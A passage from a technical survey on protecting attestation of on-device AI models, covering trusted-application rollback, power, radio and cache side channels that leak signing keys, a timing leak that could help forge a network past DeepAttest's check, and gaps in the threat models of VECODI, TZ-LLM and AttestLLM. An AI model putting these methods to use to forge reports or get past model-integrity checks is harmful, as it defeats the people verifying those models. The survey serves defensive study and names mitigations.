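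For *Spill the TeA* (2024), Busch, Mao and Payer collected 35,541 trusted applications from 1,330 phone firmware images and still found serious gaps in rollback protection across the industry. They used old applications to break into two secure-world systems on fully updated phones.

If an old version of the model checker has a bug in its comparison, the attacker can use that bug to skip the comparison or change its result. An old version of another application might also give them a way to attack the checker. Raising the model's version number doesn't stop the secure world from loading an old checker, so the device needs a protected version number for each trusted application as well as one for the model.

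### Side channels

Side channels can expose the key that signs a device's reports. To make an RSA signature, for example, a device raises a number to a secret power. A simple program goes through the exponent one bit at a time. It squares its current result for every bit, and if the bit is 1, it also multiplies by the original number. For the exponent 1011, the sequence is square and multiply, square, square and multiply, square and multiply.

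If squaring and multiplying look different in a recording of the chip's power use, an attacker can read the exponent from the sequence of operations. The chip's changing currents also give off weak radio signals, so a small coil near the chip may pick up the same pattern.

Malware can sometimes use a cache to learn about a key held in the secure world. A cache is a small, fast memory for recently used data, and on many Arm chips the two worlds share one. A program in the normal world fills part of the cache with its own data, asks the secure world for a signature, and then times how long it takes to read its data again. Reads are slower where the secure world has replaced the program's data, and which parts of the cache it replaces can depend on the key. TrustZone doesn't prevent this, because the program reads only its own data. Saß and colleagues cite an attack by Ryan that recovered a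 complete 256-bit private key from Qualcomm's keystore this way.

These leaks threaten signed reports more than the reference digest, because the digest is public. Each report gives the attacker another recording of the attestation key in use, and malware may be able to request as many reports as it needs. An attacker who recovers the key can forge reports, as with a key stolen from a TPM, but cannot defeat a comparison on the device.

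A developer can reduce the leak by writing signing code that performs the same operations and uses the same parts of the cache for every key. The device can also limit how many reports it signs. But public operations can still help an attacker. For example, Mishra and colleagues used the power pattern of a signature check to time their pulse.

Side channels are a greater threat to DeepAttest, because its fingerprint is secret. Its TEE can stop checking at the first wrong bit to save time. An attacker who can measure how long the check takes may learn how many bits were right before the first wrong one, and could use this to improve a forged network step by step. The TEE could prevent this by always checking every bit.

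### What the model-checking designs leave out

Nearly all of these attacks fall outside VECODI's threat model, which excludes fault injection, side channels and bugs in the secure world. The microcontroller prototype that signs model reports doesn't address glitching, TZ-LLM doesn't cover tampering with the memory chips, and AttestLLM trusts the operating system.

A designer who excludes "physical attacks" should say whether the exclusion covers faults caused by software, as in CLKSCREW, because the attacker never touches the device.

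The i.MX 8M flaw is a problem even for designs that exclude all physical attacks from their threat model. VECODI and TZ-LLM are both designed to protect against malware that controls the normal operating system, and both rely on TrustZone's memory rules to do so. A bootloader that changes those rules can remove this protection even if the design itself has no errors. Anyone who builds a product on such a design therefore has to test the isolation on the finished board, and again whenever the bootloader or the secure-world software changes.
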